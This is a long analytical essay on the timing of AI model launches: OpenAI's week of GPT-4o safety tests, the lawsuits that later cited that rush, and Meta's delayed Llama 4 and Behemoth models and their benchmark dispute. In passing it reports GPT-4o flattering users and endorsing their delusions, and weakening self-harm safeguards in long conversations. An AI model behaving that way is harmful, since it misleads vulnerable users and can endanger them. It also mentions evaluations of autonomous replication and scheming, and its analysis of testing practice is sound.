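OpenAI tested GPT-4o for more than a week. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) dates red teaming by outsiders from early March to late June 2024. More than 100 people took part, and together they spoke 45 languages. About ten weeks of this work came before the launch and about six after.

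Much of the red teaming that continued after GPT-4o's launch concerned the model's voice features. OpenAI had demonstrated these on 13 May but released the model with text output only. In the final phase of red teaming, testers held spoken conversations with GPT-4o in the iPhone app. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. As with Bard, a rival's event could affect when the company showed a feature without affecting when the public could use it.

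The dates don't show how thoroughly outsiders had tested the text version by 13 May, because OpenAI does not date the four phases of red teaming individually. OpenAI counted more than 70 external experts in an earlier safety update and more than 100 in August, so some of the testers probably joined after the launch.

OpenAI squeezed the last round of evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. These cover four kinds of risk:

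- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- autonomy, such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources without human help

OpenAI ran evaluations throughout training and did "a final sweep before model launch". That sweep is almost certainly the week of tests the Post described, because the preparedness team was waiting for the finished model. The rush also left the Safety Advisory Group less time to review the results.

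The Post's one week and the other reports' nine days may be the same period, since a working week with a weekend at each end is nine days and 13 May was a Monday. The 20-hour days are harder to take literally, because nine of them would total 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. But even if the source exaggerated, the account describes people trying to do all the planned work in less time. That is different from dropping tests, though exhausted people make more mistakes and have less time to catch them.

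One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI had not completely finished or verified the tests by launch day, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to launch. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests. Both accounts could be right if the team ran every test but did not check every result.

The evidence for shortened testing is much stronger than the evidence for the Google motive. The Post's three sources and Fortune's source all described a rush, and OpenAI's representative agreed that the timing was squeezed. Nobody has identified a test that OpenAI skipped. There is also no earlier plan to compare the week against, and GPT-4o was the first major use of the framework, so there is no precedent for how long the final sweep should have taken. The claim that Google's conference caused the rush depends on the weaker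 evidence about motive.

Some retellings made the story more alarming. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* said the Journal had reported concerns that GPT-4o was "too risky to deploy safely". But the employees in the Post's account had expected the model to pass its safety tests. They objected to the company treating its new safety protocol as an afterthought, a reasonable objection even if they thought the model harmless.

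Two outside groups tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model on 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". OpenAI called the tests an additional layer of validation. There is no report that it had planned to finish them before the launch, so their timing is not evidence that OpenAI postponed them because of Google's conference.

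### The dispute over persuasion

Having too little time for testing matters most when a model scores close to the threshold between two risk ratings, and most of GPT-4o's results were far from one. According to OpenAI, the model failed all 100 trials of a full test of autonomous replication and solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges. Testers could have made large errors on these tests and still reached the right rating. OpenAI rated the model's risk "low" in every category except persuasion, which it rated "medium".

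Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place. After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told others that the risk might be "high", according to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own rules did not allow. Researchers worked on a fix, according to the summary of the Journal's reporting.

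OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. OpenAI described the persuasion rating as "borderline medium" in the system card, which it published almost three months after the launch.

"Borderline" here refers to the boundary between low and medium. OpenAI found that the text version had only just crossed it, which left the model well short of a "high" rating. For the second assessment to be right, GPT-4o would have had to be near the top of the medium range or above it, so one of the two assessments was probably badly wrong. Haste could explain an error in the first, but OpenAI says the second was wrong.

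The published results favour OpenAI somewhat. The company compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, measuring how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, though they were in 3 of 12 comparisons. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the system card's discussion of persuasion doesn't mention the disputed tests. Outsiders could judge the matter if the company released those results and explained the flaw.

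The card also covers a study of the voice version with more than 3,800 participants. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. These results can't show whether the text version was safe to launch in May. The researchers surveyed participants again a week later, so the study would barely have fitted into the nine days and probably took place at another time.

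Later system cards are unlikely to clear this up, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and no longer had to rate new models on it.

### Whether anyone was harmed

None of the 2024 reports identifies a person whom GPT-4o harmed. OpenAI told Axios that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely since May. This is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because people are unlikely to notice and report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. But critics still need evidence of an actual injury.

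In spring 2025 users complained of what became GPT-4o's best-known fault, that it flattered them and endorsed their delusions. One said that after an hour of conversation it insisted he was a divine messenger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connects the problem to an update of 25 April 2025, almost a year after the launch, so nobody could have tested that version in May 2024. Blaming the squeezed week would require showing that the original model already had the fault and that more time for these tests would have exposed it. The second seems doubtful, because the framework was designed to detect catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Its closest category was persuasion, but OpenAI measured that by changes in political opinion, which would not reveal whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

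OpenAI had seen signs of a related problem during early testing, when people used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company considered these cases benign but called for further study of how such attachments might develop over time. It therefore did not need a longer final round of testing to discover that users might become attached to GPT-4o. A critic could still argue that OpenAI should have investigated further before releasing the model, but that would probably have taken months of observation, far more than the extra days the safety teams probably wanted. People who later sued OpenAI over GPT-4o nevertheless made the reports of a rushed launch part of their case.

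## The GPT-4o lawsuits: how a news report became an allegation

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, holding the company responsible for the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Adam, who had been using GPT-4o, confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide that April. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the family's lawyers said they would prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market to make billions.

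The launch date matters most to the family's claim of negligence. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product however carefully it worked, but negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care. Reasonable care is hard to argue if the company cut its safety tests to meet a deadline. The reason for the deadline matters much less. A jury could find OpenAI negligent for testing GPT-4o too little without deciding whether Google had anything to do with the 13 May launch date.

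### Tracing paragraphs 96 to 102

The *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025 describes the launch in seven numbered paragraphs. It alleges everything beyond the parents' own experience "upon information and belief", and the seven paragraphs have no footnotes. The closest they come to citing a source is the phrase "according to reports" in paragraph 97. Most of the material resembles articles that The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Fortune published in 2024.

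| Paragraph | What the lawyers allege | Closest earlier public source |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | Altman learned that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May | Fortune: OpenAI knew Google planned to preview a similar model |
| 96 | OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 | Nothing in the Post or Fortune |
| 96 | Altman moved the launch to the day before Google's event | The Journal and Fortune: OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch before Google |
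| 97 | OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week | The Post: testing took one week |
| 98 | Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | Fortune: Mira Murati refused them |
| 98 | OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe | The Post: an anonymous employee |
| 99 | The preparedness team called the process "squeezed" | The Post: one anonymous representative of the team |
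| 99 | Employees were dismayed at OpenAI's treatment of its new safety protocol | The Post |
| 100 | The launch triggered an exodus that began with Ilya Sutskever | His resignation was public, but the cause is the lawyers' inference |
| 101 | Jan Leike resigned and said safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Leike's own public statement |
| 102 | William Saunders saw "rushed and not very solid" safety work | The Post: Saunders, who had left in February 2024 |

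The most important allegation is that OpenAI "had planned to release GPT-4o later that year". If this is true, Altman brought the launch forward, possibly by months, rather than just picking a convenient day in May. That is the first of the four claims and the one with the least support in the 2024 reporting. The lawyers don't say which month OpenAI had originally planned for, and they don't mention a schedule or an employee who saw one.

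They may have a source they chose not to mention. But two paragraphs later they credit a quotation to "an OpenAI employee", and they could easily have done the same here. More likely they started from the motive and reasoned that if OpenAI rushed to beat Google, it must have meant to launch later. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes the motive, so it can't also be evidence that OpenAI had that motive.

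The allegation is still some evidence of an earlier plan, because lawyers who sign a complaint vouch that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be after more investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers in this position would allege an earlier plan in 90% of cases where one existed and in 60% of cases where none did. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance of an earlier plan should raise that estimate to 60%.

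Google I/O is a public conference whose date is set well in advance, though the word "learned" makes the date sound like a secret that reached Altman. OpenAI might have learned privately what Google was going to show there. But if OpenAI had chosen 13 May before hearing about Google's model, the model could not be the reason for the date, although the conference still could be.

The sentence about testing ends with "according to reports", which seems to cover both the "months of planned safety evaluation" and the single week. The Post reported only the week. The "months" may come from a later suit, in which lawyers compared that week with the more than six months OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4. The length of that earlier evaluation suggests what OpenAI once thought sensible, but it isn't evidence of what the company planned for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also started other testing of GPT-4o about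 ten weeks before the launch.

The claim in paragraph 98 that Altman "personally overruled" the safety staff differs from the published account, in which the staff pleaded with Murati and she refused. She may have been passing on his decision. But the Raines sued Altman, not Murati, so their lawyers had a reason to attribute the decision to him. The lawyers also allege that unnamed employees "overrode recommendations to delay launch" (paragraph 23) and that unnamed investors pressed OpenAI to hurry for "financial and/or competitive objectives" (paragraph 24). Lawyers commonly allege several versions of events before they have seen the other side's documents, and paragraph 98 read alone makes these lawyers seem more certain that it was Altman than the full complaint does.

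The lawyers also left out parts of the press reports that favored OpenAI. The representative who called the timing "squeezed" told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, and the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. The lawyers write that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required outside auditors "for high-risk systems", but OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk no higher than medium. They introduce Saunders's criticism with "After the rushed launch". He did speak after the launch, but he had resigned before the testing began. Sutskever did leave the day after the launch, but he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so GPT-4o can hardly have been the main cause.

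### Two errors in the background

A wrong date in paragraph 93 raises a question about how careful the lawyers were. They write that tensions at OpenAI "boiled over in November 2023", when Altman decided to release ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses, despite warnings from the safety team. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August 2023. The lawyers may have been thinking of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November. Their version puts a disputed release just before the board dismissed Altman, but ChatGPT Enterprise had launched more than two months earlier.

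Two paragraphs later they write that "every board member who fired him was forced out", but Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

Both mistakes make the story neater and make OpenAI look worse. Launch dates are public, so getting one wrong is a reason to treat the claim about an internal plan, which outsiders can't check, with caution. It is only a modest reason, because lawyers probably take less care over background than over the facts their case depends on. The complaint is much more specific where the lawyers had documents, such as Adam's chat history and OpenAI's published rules for the model.

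### How the wording hardened

Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, four concerning people who died and three brought by survivors. In a press release, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) wrote that OpenAI had compressed months of testing into a week "to beat Google's Gemini to market". Gemini had been on the market since December 2023. Google was preparing an addition to it in May 2024, which the press release misdescribed as a race to be first. The Raines had described researchers leaving OpenAI in an "exodus", but the press release said they had "resigned in protest".

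Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died in July 2025, sued OpenAI in mid-2026. Her lawyers' *Complaint* contains the most definite account of the launch so far. The Raines' lawyers wrote that OpenAI "had planned" a later release and that Altman "moved up" the launch. Carrier's lawyers write that OpenAI "had scheduled" the release for later in the year, after "rigorous safety testing", and that Altman "scrapped that plan" and "ordered a rushed launch". They also allege that he wanted "to steal the spotlight", a motive the Raines' lawyers had left readers to infer from the dates. Two paragraphs later, they shorten the single week of testing to "under one week".

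Lawyers kept alleging the specific motive, and did so more explicitly as they filed more suits. Carrier's complaint is vaguer only in its introduction, where her lawyers write that OpenAI was "facing competition from other AI companies" and feared it was falling behind. The Raines' introduction similarly refers to "competition from Google and others". Lawyers have good reason to include a general version, since they can prove general competition without finding out what anyone at OpenAI thought about 14 May.

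Nobody added evidence for the specific version of the claim as the news report became an allegation. Carrier's lawyers cite news coverage in more than 20 footnotes, but the paragraph about Google has none. They also quote six witnesses from Musk v. Altman on Altman's honesty and OpenAI's approach to safety, but they cite no testimony from that trial to support their claim about the launch date. Coverage of the trial doesn't report any such testimony either.

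Some of the new sources don't fit the launch they are cited for. Carrier's lawyers quote a tester who called the reduction in testing time "reckless", citing a Financial Times article from April 2025. The article appeared eleven months after GPT-4o came out, and its headline uses the present tense "slashes" for OpenAI's cut in testing time, so the tester was probably talking about a newer model. To show that rushed launches had "infuriated" Sutskever, the lawyers cite a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out. If he was already angry then, the article is evidence of a long-running dispute and weakens the claim that GPT-4o drove him out.

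The lawyers also write that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board. They mention Murati's testimony that he lied to her about a review, but not her testimony that she then made sure the review took place. They say Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's board had not known about the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The main reports of her testimony concern ChatGPT in November 2022, so the lawyers or the local news report they cite probably named the wrong product.

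Another suit from that summer, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, repeats the Carrier passage about the Google launch word for word. The passage is still one allegation, however many complaints include it. Shared text is common in litigation of this kind. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits had the same counsel and large identical passages.

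### Whether more testing would have helped

The Raines' lawyers have a better argument about harm than any in the 2024 reporting, because they point to a particular test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new results for GPT-4o. In the self-harm instructions category, GPT-4o's success rate was 100% in tests with a single harmful request but 73.5% in longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

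On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The statement supports the lawyers' view that the fault was real and that the right test would have revealed it.

It is much less clear that the launch date was why OpenAI didn't run such a test. OpenAI published the comparison more than a year after the launch, long after any pressure from Google's conference had ended. It may not have had a suitable test in May 2024, in which case a few more weeks of the planned evaluations would have produced more single-request results. With more time, someone might have thought of trying longer conversations, but that is a guess. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times after launch, so the 2025 score may be for a different version from the one it launched.

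The amended complaint gives two competing explanations of the harm. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with instructions to keep the conversation going and offer support. In paragraphs 104 and 105, the lawyers blame haste, which they say left OpenAI with contradictory rules. In paragraph 123, they write that OpenAI made the change on purpose to keep users engaged. If the change was deliberate, more time for testing might not have altered the rules.

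The family's side seems to prefer the second version. A one-page *News Alert* (2025) about the amendment contrasts the original complaint's claim of a launch without adequate testing with "something more damning" in OpenAI's own policy documents. It says the legal theory moved from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The amended complaint still includes the story about Google, but the case depends on it less.

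The account given by Carrier's lawyers further weakens the link to the launch. They say ChatGPT kept responding appropriately to her daughter throughout 2024, until later updates changed its behaviour. They list updates in November 2024 and from January to July 2025, and date the model's memory feature to September 2024. Nobody could have tested those changes in May 2024, whatever the launch date. A negligence claim could instead rest on how OpenAI tested the updates, but Google's 2024 conference would be irrelevant to that claim.

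The lawyers in both cases also point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $300 billion about a year later, and they present this as the reward for rushing. But OpenAI released several other products in that period, and a one-day lead over Google can't explain much of the increase.

### What OpenAI answered

In its response to the Raines on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. NBC News reported the filing in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, and paraphrased OpenAI as saying that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

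That reply doesn't contradict the reports that testing was squeezed into a week. That week was for evaluating catastrophic risks, and OpenAI could have tested for mental health problems separately, without rushing. Its description of the tests as "thorough" is harder to reconcile with the later results for long conversations, unless it meant thorough by the standards of early 2024. A dated list of the tests would show what OpenAI meant.

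Press accounts of the filing mention no specific response about Google or an earlier release date. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, OpenAI and Altman issued a general denial, which rejects all the allegations at once without discussing them individually. Defendants do this routinely, so the denial is hardly evidence either way about paragraph 96. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained to NBC News that OpenAI had ignored "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". But a defendant at that stage doesn't know what else the other side will ask for, so it has little reason to volunteer its launch plans, even if they would help it.

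OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, describes how the company intends to conduct such cases and doesn't mention the timing of the launch. OpenAI had given the court Adam's chat transcripts under seal. In a December update, it wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, a disagreement that didn't involve company records.

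OpenAI has argued in later filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families could no longer rely on strict product liability. They would depend more on showing that OpenAI was careless, so they would have a stronger reason to demand its test plans and launch schedule.

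### Where the cases stand, and what discovery could reveal

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination means one judge handles the preparations for related cases from different counties. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists all seven of the November 2025 suits. Focal News reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026 and was before Judge Ethan Schulman.

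Coverage of the coordinated cases up to that date mentions no trial date, no ruling on whether OpenAI was at fault, and no unsealed document about the launch. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let a family proceed with a related federal case in April. The dispute was about whether the family had improperly filed two suits, so he did not need to consider when or why OpenAI released GPT-4o.

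The lawsuits now cover deaths long after the launch. The newest case that Focal News describes concerns conversations in spring 2026, almost two years after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. OpenAI could reasonably object that its plans for May 2024 are irrelevant to such a case. The Raines and the other early plaintiffs have a better claim to see those plans.

In discovery, the families' lawyers can ask for the launch calendar and its earlier versions. An entry from March 2024 that put the launch in the summer or autumn would support paragraph 96 better than all the reporting so far, while one that already gave 13 May would badly weaken it. If OpenAI deleted the old versions or never kept a formal calendar, other records could help. The preparedness team booked human evaluators in several cities before the launch, so the contracts for that work should show when it expected to need them. The party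 invitations, webcast arrangements and test plans would also have dates.

Messages would be better evidence of motive, especially one in which whoever first proposed 13 May gave a reason. The lawyers can also question Altman and Murati under oath. Murati could say whether Altman gave her the date, whether an earlier plan existed and what she told the staff who wanted more time. Her testimony in Musk's case shows she is willing to contradict Altman. The anonymous representative who told the Post about the April meeting would be another good witness, because he asked OpenAI's leaders about the schedule before the launch.

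The public may never see any of this, because companies usually hand over documents under a protective order that stops the other side's lawyers from sharing confidential business records. The documents tend to become public only when someone files them to support an argument or shows them at trial, and even then the company can ask the judge to seal them. The mid-2026 complaints contain no new evidence, but that may be because the families' lawyers had not yet received any documents or were forbidden to quote them.

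A settlement would probably end the chance of disclosure. OpenAI could pay the families without admitting fault, and the agreement could require their lawyers to return or destroy the documents they had received. A family might sensibly accept, since a trial would expose its private life and could still end in defeat. Musk wanted control over OpenAI's future and could afford to go to trial, which is partly why the public has seen so many of the company's emails from 2015 to 2023. The families have less money and different aims, and they could settle without learning why OpenAI chose 13 May.

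## Llama 4 and Behemoth: one model family both delayed and called rushed

The families suing OpenAI allege that it launched GPT-4o earlier than planned. Meta repeatedly postponed its Llama 4 models, but critics still called the launch rushed.

Llama is Meta's family of AI models, which outsiders can download and run. On Friday 4 April 2025, The Information reported that Meta had pushed back Llama 4 at least twice and could do so again. Two people familiar with the matter said Meta was aiming to release it later that month. They said Meta had delayed the model partly because it fell short of the company's hopes on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and maths. Meta also worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation.

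Meta released two Llama 4 models the next day, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training. Within days, The Information wrote that Meta "may have rushed the release". The report relied on what developers found when they tried the models, and did not cite anyone who had taken part in the decision to release them.

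### Late against the plan, early against readiness

A release can be both late and rushed. Let *P* be the planned date, *D* the actual release date and *R* the date when the model would have met the company's own standard. The release is late against the plan if *D* comes after *P*, and early against readiness if *D* comes before *R*. Both are true when

*P* < *D* < *R*.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, but the model needs work until 1 June. If the company releases it on 1 May, the release is two months behind schedule and a month before the model is ready. The more optimistic the original plan, the longer the period in which any release would be both delayed and rushed.

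Delays can also make a company rush, because each one makes the next more embarrassing. Competitors keep improving, so a model that would have impressed people in January may look ordinary by April. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. Like Llama, it was free to download, and it reportedly cost far less to train than many leading models. Meta was "reportedly sent into panic mode", according to a VentureBeat article quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Multimodal Llama 4 Models, Previews Behemoth*. Such pressure can lead a company to raise the standard it sets for its model while making it less willing to wait until the model meets that standard. Google faced the same conflict with Gemini in 2023.

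Outsiders can't observe *R*, and even insiders may disagree about it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, said the company had released the models as soon as they were ready. He explained the uneven quality of answers across services by saying it would take several days for all the public versions to get "dialed in", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. On his account, the models were finished, but the services running them were still setting them up. Meta could probably have avoided some of the bad first impressions by giving the services a few more days.

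The evidence on how long Meta spent on the last stages of work is slight. At the end of January, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said "Llama 4 mini" had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that model became Scout, Meta had at least nine weeks for further training and testing. OpenAI spent about half a year on these stages for GPT-4, but that doesn't show nine weeks was too short, because Scout was a small model and the field had sped up since GPT-4.

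### Why a Saturday in early April

The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that when someone asked Zuckerberg why Meta had released Llama 4 at a weekend, he replied, "That's when it was ready." His answer is plausible because the project was already late, and a team that has missed several dates has little reason to wait for a weekday. But it is weak evidence, since he would probably have given the same answer if a competitor had prompted the launch.

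In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the choice of day "utterly bizarre" for such an important product. He also found a change in Meta's public Llama code that suggested the company had planned to launch on Monday 7 April and brought the date forward. Outsiders don't have evidence from a company's own files for most launches, but this date could have been a placeholder or a deadline for the code alone.

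The Saturday launch is also some evidence of a late change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies make 2% of their planned launches on a Saturday, but 10% of those they reschedule at the last moment. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which would raise the probability of a late change from 25% to 63%. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that OpenAI also releases things at weekends. If the figure for planned launches were 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 40%.

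If Meta did move the launch from Monday to Saturday, most of the proposed explanations don't account for the change. LlamaCon, Meta's first AI conference for developers, was more than three weeks away, on 29 April, so it didn't require a weekend launch. An end-of-month deadline wouldn't have required one either. If Meta expected a competitor to release a model that Sunday or Monday, that would explain the change, but no insider has named such a release.

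Meta may also have moved the launch forward to counter Friday's article in The Information about delays. It could hardly have prepared a launch overnight, but it could have brought forward one that was two days away. This explanation rests only on the order of events, and nobody at Meta has confirmed it. Two more days would have made almost no difference to testing.

The more important question is why Meta launched in early April instead of waiting another month or two. According to Lambert, many people had expected Llama 4 to come out at LlamaCon. The conference could explain why Meta wanted the models out by the end of April, since developers would have had time to try them beforehand, but not why it gave up more than three weeks it could have spent improving them.

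Competitors were about to release models. Lambert wrote that Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was "around the corner" and that OpenAI had teased a downloadable model. Qwen was a direct rival to Llama, so Meta had good reason to go first. But Lambert did not claim that Qwen had determined Meta's release date. He asked whether Meta had panicked and felt that this was its one chance to have a leading model, and he left the question open.

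The evidence for an internal deadline comes from an anonymous post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta over Llama 4. According to Neowin's translation, the poster wrote that Meta might stop further investment if the team missed a deadline at the end of April. Nobody has verified that the poster worked there. An April deadline fits The Information's report that Meta was aiming for that month, but the post appeared later, so the poster could have taken the detail from the report. The poster had also heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Lambert notes that the head of AI research had left a few days before the launch, but thought this was probably unrelated to Llama 4.

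An internal April deadline is the most likely of these explanations because it fits what the two sources told The Information before the launch. It is also compatible with the others, since Meta could have set the deadline because of LlamaCon or Qwen, or because its managers were tired of waiting.

### The benchmark dispute

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Maverick scored 1417 and took second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers then noticed that Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released. Meta's launch post had said the score came from an "experimental chat version". Two days after the launch, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

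This is better evidence that Meta wanted a high ranking than that it was in a hurry. Making a special version for one test takes extra work, though apparently not much. Zuckerberg later said in a podcast interview, quoted by Willison (2025), that it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could reach the top. The submitted version also had "03-26" in its name. If that is a date, Meta had made it by 26 March, ten days before the launch, and not at the last minute.

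The anonymous author's more serious accusation was that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. A model trained that way can score well because it has already seen the questions. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." No document or named witness has contradicted him.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, seemed to some readers to contradict Al-Dahle in January 2026, when he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This suggests that Meta switched models for more than one benchmark, which is more than it had disclosed. But choosing the best version for each test is different from training on the test questions, so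 LeCun and Al-Dahle could both be right.

LeCun's account of the benchmarks is probably second-hand, because he did not lead the team that built Llama 4. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also had reasons to be harsh. He was leaving to start a company based on a different approach, considered language models a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence, and was unhappy about how Meta had reorganised its AI research. But he was senior enough to know that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. None of his reported remarks concern the launch date.

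Gaps in Meta's published results are more relevant to whether it rushed. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once, though it had trained the model on passages of up to 256,000 tokens. Meta's post mentions two tests of this ability. In one, the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text, and the other measures how well Scout predicted long passages of computer code. Lambert complained, not quite accurately, that Meta had published only the first, a simple test. Neither test shows whether Scout can reason about what it has read. Meta may have run harder tests and kept the results private, or it may not have had time for them.

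There is no comparable evidence about safety testing. Meta's launch post describes red teaming by people and by an automated system that imitates attackers of medium skill, but gives no dates. When critics called Llama 4 rushed, they mostly meant it was disappointing and confusingly presented. An early release could still be riskier for Meta than for OpenAI or Google, because Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded. None of these accounts identifies anyone harmed by Scout or Maverick. They describe damage to Meta's reputation and to developers who had chosen Maverick because of a score that the public version could not match.

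### What happened to Behemoth

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth (carried in Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). Meta had planned to release the model in April to coincide with LlamaCon, but moved its internal target to June and then to autumn or later. People familiar with the matter said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release.

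The Journal's report is good evidence that the date moved, because its sources gave three successive targets. Reuters, Fortune and The Decoder also published the story, but they took it from the Journal, so it counts as one report. A Meta spokesman declined to comment. Meta had no broken promise to explain, because it had never publicly committed to a date, as Nusca (2025) noted in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*.

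Meta made the delay more awkward by announcing Behemoth too early, with claims that people could check once the model was released. On 5 April it had claimed that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths benchmarks. The Journal's sources said engineers and researchers were now worried that its performance would not match Meta's public statements. The comparison was also going out of date, because Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Lambert judged better than Behemoth.

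It is less clear whether competitors caused the delay. The doubts the Journal reported were partly about whether Behemoth improved on Meta's own earlier models, which would have been a problem even without rivals. The Journal also pointed to delays at OpenAI and to Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had announced but not released. Some researchers thought progress was becoming slower and more expensive across the industry. If so, several companies could have postponed models at about the same time without reacting to each other.

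Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on a personal website, that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly, which fits the Journal's report. Fortune (2026) also treats the April 2025 release of Llama 4 as Meta's last before a new model family arrived a year later. Behemoth, like Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, is missing from lists of releases.

### What Meta's managers wrote about rivals

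The writer Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and others sued Meta for using their books to train its models, and their copyright lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, made some of the company's internal messages public. In an October 2023 email, reported in The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI*, Al-Dahle told the Meta researcher Hugo Touvron that their goal "needs to be GPT4" and that Meta had to learn to build frontier models and "win this race".

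The email shows that the man in charge of Llama was targeting OpenAI's model. But he wrote it eighteen months before Llama 4 came out, and he set a goal for quality, not a release date. It also adds little to what Meta said publicly. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead".

Another message shows that rivalry could affect what Meta trained its models on, whether or not it affected when Meta released them. Sony Theakanath, a product director, wrote that LibGen, an online library of pirated books, was "essential" for Meta to match the best models' scores. According to Windows Central, he added that OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, were known "through word of mouth" to be using it.

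Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that Chhabria focused on why Meta had copied the books. The authors' lawyers had little reason to ask for a launch schedule, so its absence from the published messages is not evidence that rivals had no effect on the schedule.

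### Meta's models in 2026

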